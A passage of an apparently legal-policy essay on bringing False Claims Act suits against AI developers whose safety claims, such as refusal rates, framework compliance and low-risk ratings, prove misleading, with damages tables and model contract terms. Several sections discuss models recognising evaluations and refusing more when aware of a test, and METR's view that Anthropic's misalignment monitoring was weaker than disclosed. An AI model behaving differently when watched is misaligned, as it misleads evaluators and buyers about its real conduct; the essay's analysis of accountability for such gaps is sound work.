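Anthropic later used another model to review the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The company found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

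By that account, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so a suit over it would probably fail for lack of knowledge. Brinsa describes another unnoticed error, in which an evaluation prompt told Claude that it had no internet access although the test machines were connected. That mistake lasted about three months, so a description of a safeguard can evidently be wrong for a long time without anyone lying.

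In the hypothetical case, the managers knew about the gap, but when they found out also matters. If they learned of it in March and corrected nothing, the engineer's best evidence concerns the invoices from April onwards.

The word "every" makes the developer's sentence false if even one group of customers is exempt. But the agency was paying for its own use of the model, and if the filter checked all of the agency's traffic, the developer can argue that the agency got what it paid for. The engineer could reply that a government has an obvious interest in stopping other customers from making biological weapons. That interest is real but hard to convert into a financial loss, so the safeguard claim ranks below the changed score.

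### A true score that leaves out the failures

Suppose the five runs produced refusal rates of 89, 90, 91, 92 and 98 percent, and the developer published only the 98 percent result. The average is 92 percent, below the contract's minimum. Under the half-truth rule in *Escobar*, a court could find the card misleading because a reader would assume that 98 percent was typical.

The developer may have had a good reason to publish that run. If the team repaired a fault in the test after each of the first four attempts, the fifth result is the most accurate. The case therefore depends on why the team chose that run. An email proposing to "use the good one" would help the engineer more than the four missing scores would.

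A result can also mislead if the model detected that it was being tested. Suppose the log of the 98 percent run shows that the model mentioned the test in its responses to 800 of the 1,000 requests and refused all 800. It refused only 180 of the other 200, or 90 percent. The published figure is correct, but 90 percent may better predict how the model responds to real users. The developer's experts could answer that the other 200 requests were harder, and 20 failures are not much evidence for deciding whether they are right.

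Developers can protect themselves by disclosing this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". METR had warned in March that this awareness might weaken the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. After a disclosure like Anthropic's, a buyer can hardly claim that it didn't know about the problem. A relator would need to show that the developer knew the problem was much worse than it had admitted, as Markus alleged about Aerojet's partial disclosure.

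### A promise to follow an ambiguous framework

OpenAI used the system card published with GPT-5.3-Codex to explain how it interpreted the disputed wording, Nolan reported. That would help a developer in court, because readers of the card would know which interpretation the company had used. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

Suppose that in the invented case, compliance staff wrote a month before release that the framework required the safeguard, and a manager answered, "Just say it's ambiguous." After *SuperValu*, that exchange would be good evidence of what the company believed. The engineer would still have to persuade the court that the staff had read the framework correctly, because if they had misread it, the company's statement of compliance would have been true.

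The agency may not have taken the framework literally either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a risk threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. If agency officials expected the same, a technical breach might not have affected their decision to pay.

A developer can also loosen its framework, which leaves less to breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, and for adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

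A claim of compliance is still easier to test than a judgement about overall risk, because a judge can decide what a written rule means.

### A judgement that the risk is low

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Three METR researchers assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

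Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it doesn't establish how good the monitoring was. But it illustrates how a conclusion can be right but poorly supported. A relator who proves only that the support was poor will probably lose. Under *Omnicare*'s test for opinions, the engineer would have to show that the people who wrote "low" did not believe it, relied on a false fact, or concealed how little work they did.

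Anthropic's rating would be a poor target for such a suit. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company raised the rating from "very low" even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. A developer trying to mislead its customers would be more likely to choose a lower rating than its arguments supported.

An engineer might instead look for a false factual statement within the judgement. In May, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because other evidence supported it, so correcting the count would hardly have changed a buyer's mind. A hypothetical email that read "we haven't done the analysis, just write low" would be far more useful to a relator.

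### No agreed way to measure a model

Developers can argue that nobody knows how to measure what they are accused of misstating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Federal guidance doesn't solve this problem. O'Melveny describes the National Institute of Standards and Technology's principles as too general to show a company what compliance requires.

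Even experts with extensive access may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A relator can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over how the developer reported a test rather than what the model can do. The relator can prove that the model refused 800 of 1,000 requests and that the developer reported 980 without settling how dangerous the model is. The same approach works when the developer hid test runs or when staff had switched off a filter. It doesn't work when the dispute is about the overall level of risk, or about a threshold that nobody can reliably measure.

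### Agencies that keep paying

Federal agencies buy AI models mainly for their capabilities, and may keep paying for a model after learning that a safety claim about it was false. Fina and Suzor warn that an agency that knowingly accepts some error may have implicitly consented to a model's inaccuracy, and a court might then find a misstatement immaterial.

The best reply is that an agency that accepted a model failing on 5 percent of dangerous requests did not agree to one failing on 20 percent. This is persuasive as long as the agency hasn't seen the real figure. But if the agency reruns the test, finds the 20 percent failure rate and still pays the next invoice in full, the developer has a strong argument that the figure never mattered.

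An agency could answer that argument by cancelling the contract, but it may be unwilling to do so if its staff depend on the model. It could instead keep the model and pay less for it. The lower price would be evidence that the agency cared about the refusal rate and would help measure the loss.

### Damages when the model worked

As Higginbotham suggested about the altered guardrails, a product that works may cause the government no loss.

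Suppose, however, that the contract cuts the price by 1 percent for every percentage point below the 95 percent minimum. At 80 percent, the agency should have paid 15 percent less, so it lost $3 million. Triple damages are $9 million. The penalties on 12 invoices add $171,696 to $343,428, for a total of about $9.2 million to $9.3 million. If the government takes over the case and wins, the engineer receives $1.4 million to $2.3 million before tax.

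| How the court measures the loss | Loss | Developer owes | Engineer's share if the government intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole price | $20 million | $60.2 million to $60.3 million | $9.0 million to $15.1 million |
| Price reduction for a true score of 80 percent | $3 million | $9.2 million to $9.3 million | $1.4 million to $2.3 million |
| Price reduction for an average score of 92 percent | $0.6 million | $2.0 million to $2.1 million | $0.3 million to $0.5 million |
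| No loss, only penalties | Nothing | $0.17 million to $0.34 million | $0.03 million to $0.09 million |

These figures assume a win at trial. If the developer settled the $3 million case for double the loss, as in many of the cybersecurity cases, the engineer would receive $0.9 million to $1.5 million, less than the $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked. The reduction of 1 percent per point is arbitrary. An agency that cared a lot about weapons requests could set it at 3 percent, which would triple the loss, but a bidder would probably charge more to accept the risk.

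### Trade secrets and classified evidence

Some safety claims rest on evidence that a developer will try hard to keep out of court. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

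Judges regularly handle trade secrets, and they can restrict documents to lawyers and approved experts and close part of a hearing. Proving that a refusal rate was changed might require only one log and a few emails, whereas a trial over the claim that "the risk is low" might require the developer's most sensitive research. Anthropic's newer agreement with METR could be a model for handling disputes over redactions. As Neely explains, the company can redact only predefined categories of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. However, Anthropic still decides what belongs in each category, and a judge should not give a defendant that power.

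The evidence may also disappear. Fina and Suzor point out that a model can change so much before a lawsuit that the disputed version no longer exists. The seal on a qui tam suit could make this worse, because a developer that hasn't heard about the suit has less reason to keep an old version. Investigators can reduce the risk by demanding the records early, although that will probably alert the developer.

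Classified contracts are a harder problem because, under the state secrets privilege, the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the only log came from a classified system, the court might dismiss the suit. An agency-run reward programme would work better in these cases, because investigators with security clearance could check the log and pay the engineer without a public trial.

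### Contract terms that would make a case easier to prove

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main buying agency, has drafted a standard clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the March draft covered performance standards and would override a seller's commercial terms. The override could matter in court if the seller's terms disclaim any promise about accuracy.

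GSA revised the clause on 17 June, and its new title refers to safeguarding data within large language models. The clause was still a proposal then, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Individual agencies can negotiate more specific safety terms without waiting for it to be finalized.

A useful term would name the test, its version and the minimum score. It would require the developer to test the same model and safeguards that the agency will use, and to repeat the test after every major update. It would also make payment depend on the result and require the developer to keep the logs and a copy of the model until the period for lawsuits has passed. For example:

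*The contractor will run Test A, version 3, on the model supplied under this contract and report every completed run. If the average refusal rate is below 95 percent, the agency will reduce the invoice by 1 percent for each percentage point of the shortfall.*

Under this wording, the hidden runs would be a breach that anyone could calculate, because the average of 92 percent requires a 3 percent payment reduction. But calling a test a condition of payment isn't enough under *Escobar* if the agency ignores the condition. Officials would have to apply the reduction whenever a developer missed the minimum, even when the sum was small and the model was popular.

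### Fixed reporting formats

A standard form could help even where no contract sets a minimum score. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A form for system cards might ask:

- How many times did you run this test, and what was every score?
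- Which version of the model did you test, and with which safeguards?
- How often did the model show signs of recognising the test?
- Which customers, contractors or employees can use the model without each safeguard?

A developer that wanted to hide four failed runs would have to answer "five", lie, or leave an obvious blank. If it lied, the engineer could rely on the false answer instead of having to argue that a true score was misleading.

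The form would need an "unknown" option, since a company may not be able to tell whether a model recognised a test. It should also specify the questions without requiring particular tests, because models quickly outgrow them. If the form required the same test for ten years, the answers, though accurate, would soon be unimportant.

### A statutory definition of materiality

A legislature that created a separate bounty for AI safety claims could define which errors matter. It might presume that a misstatement is material if it moves a result across a contract's minimum or a threshold in the developer's own framework. In the invented case, reporting 98 percent instead of 97 would then be immaterial, while reporting 98 instead of 80 would be material even if the agency kept paying. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the agency knew the true figure when it agreed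 to the price.

Such a rule would make outcomes easier to predict, which would help relators' lawyers and honest developers. It would also give developers a reason to publish fewer thresholds, so the law would have to require them to publish some. A state could adopt the definition for its own statute, but only Congress could change the federal False Claims Act.

For frameworks, the law could require a developer to publish its interpretation of any disputed rule before releasing a model, and hold it to that interpretation until it announced a change. No definition can settle whether a judgement that the risk is low is true, but the law could require the developer to state who made the judgement, what evidence they considered and whether any of them disagreed. The engineer still couldn't sue on the ground that "low" was wrong, but could sue if the developer wrote that its reviewers were unanimous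 when two had objected.
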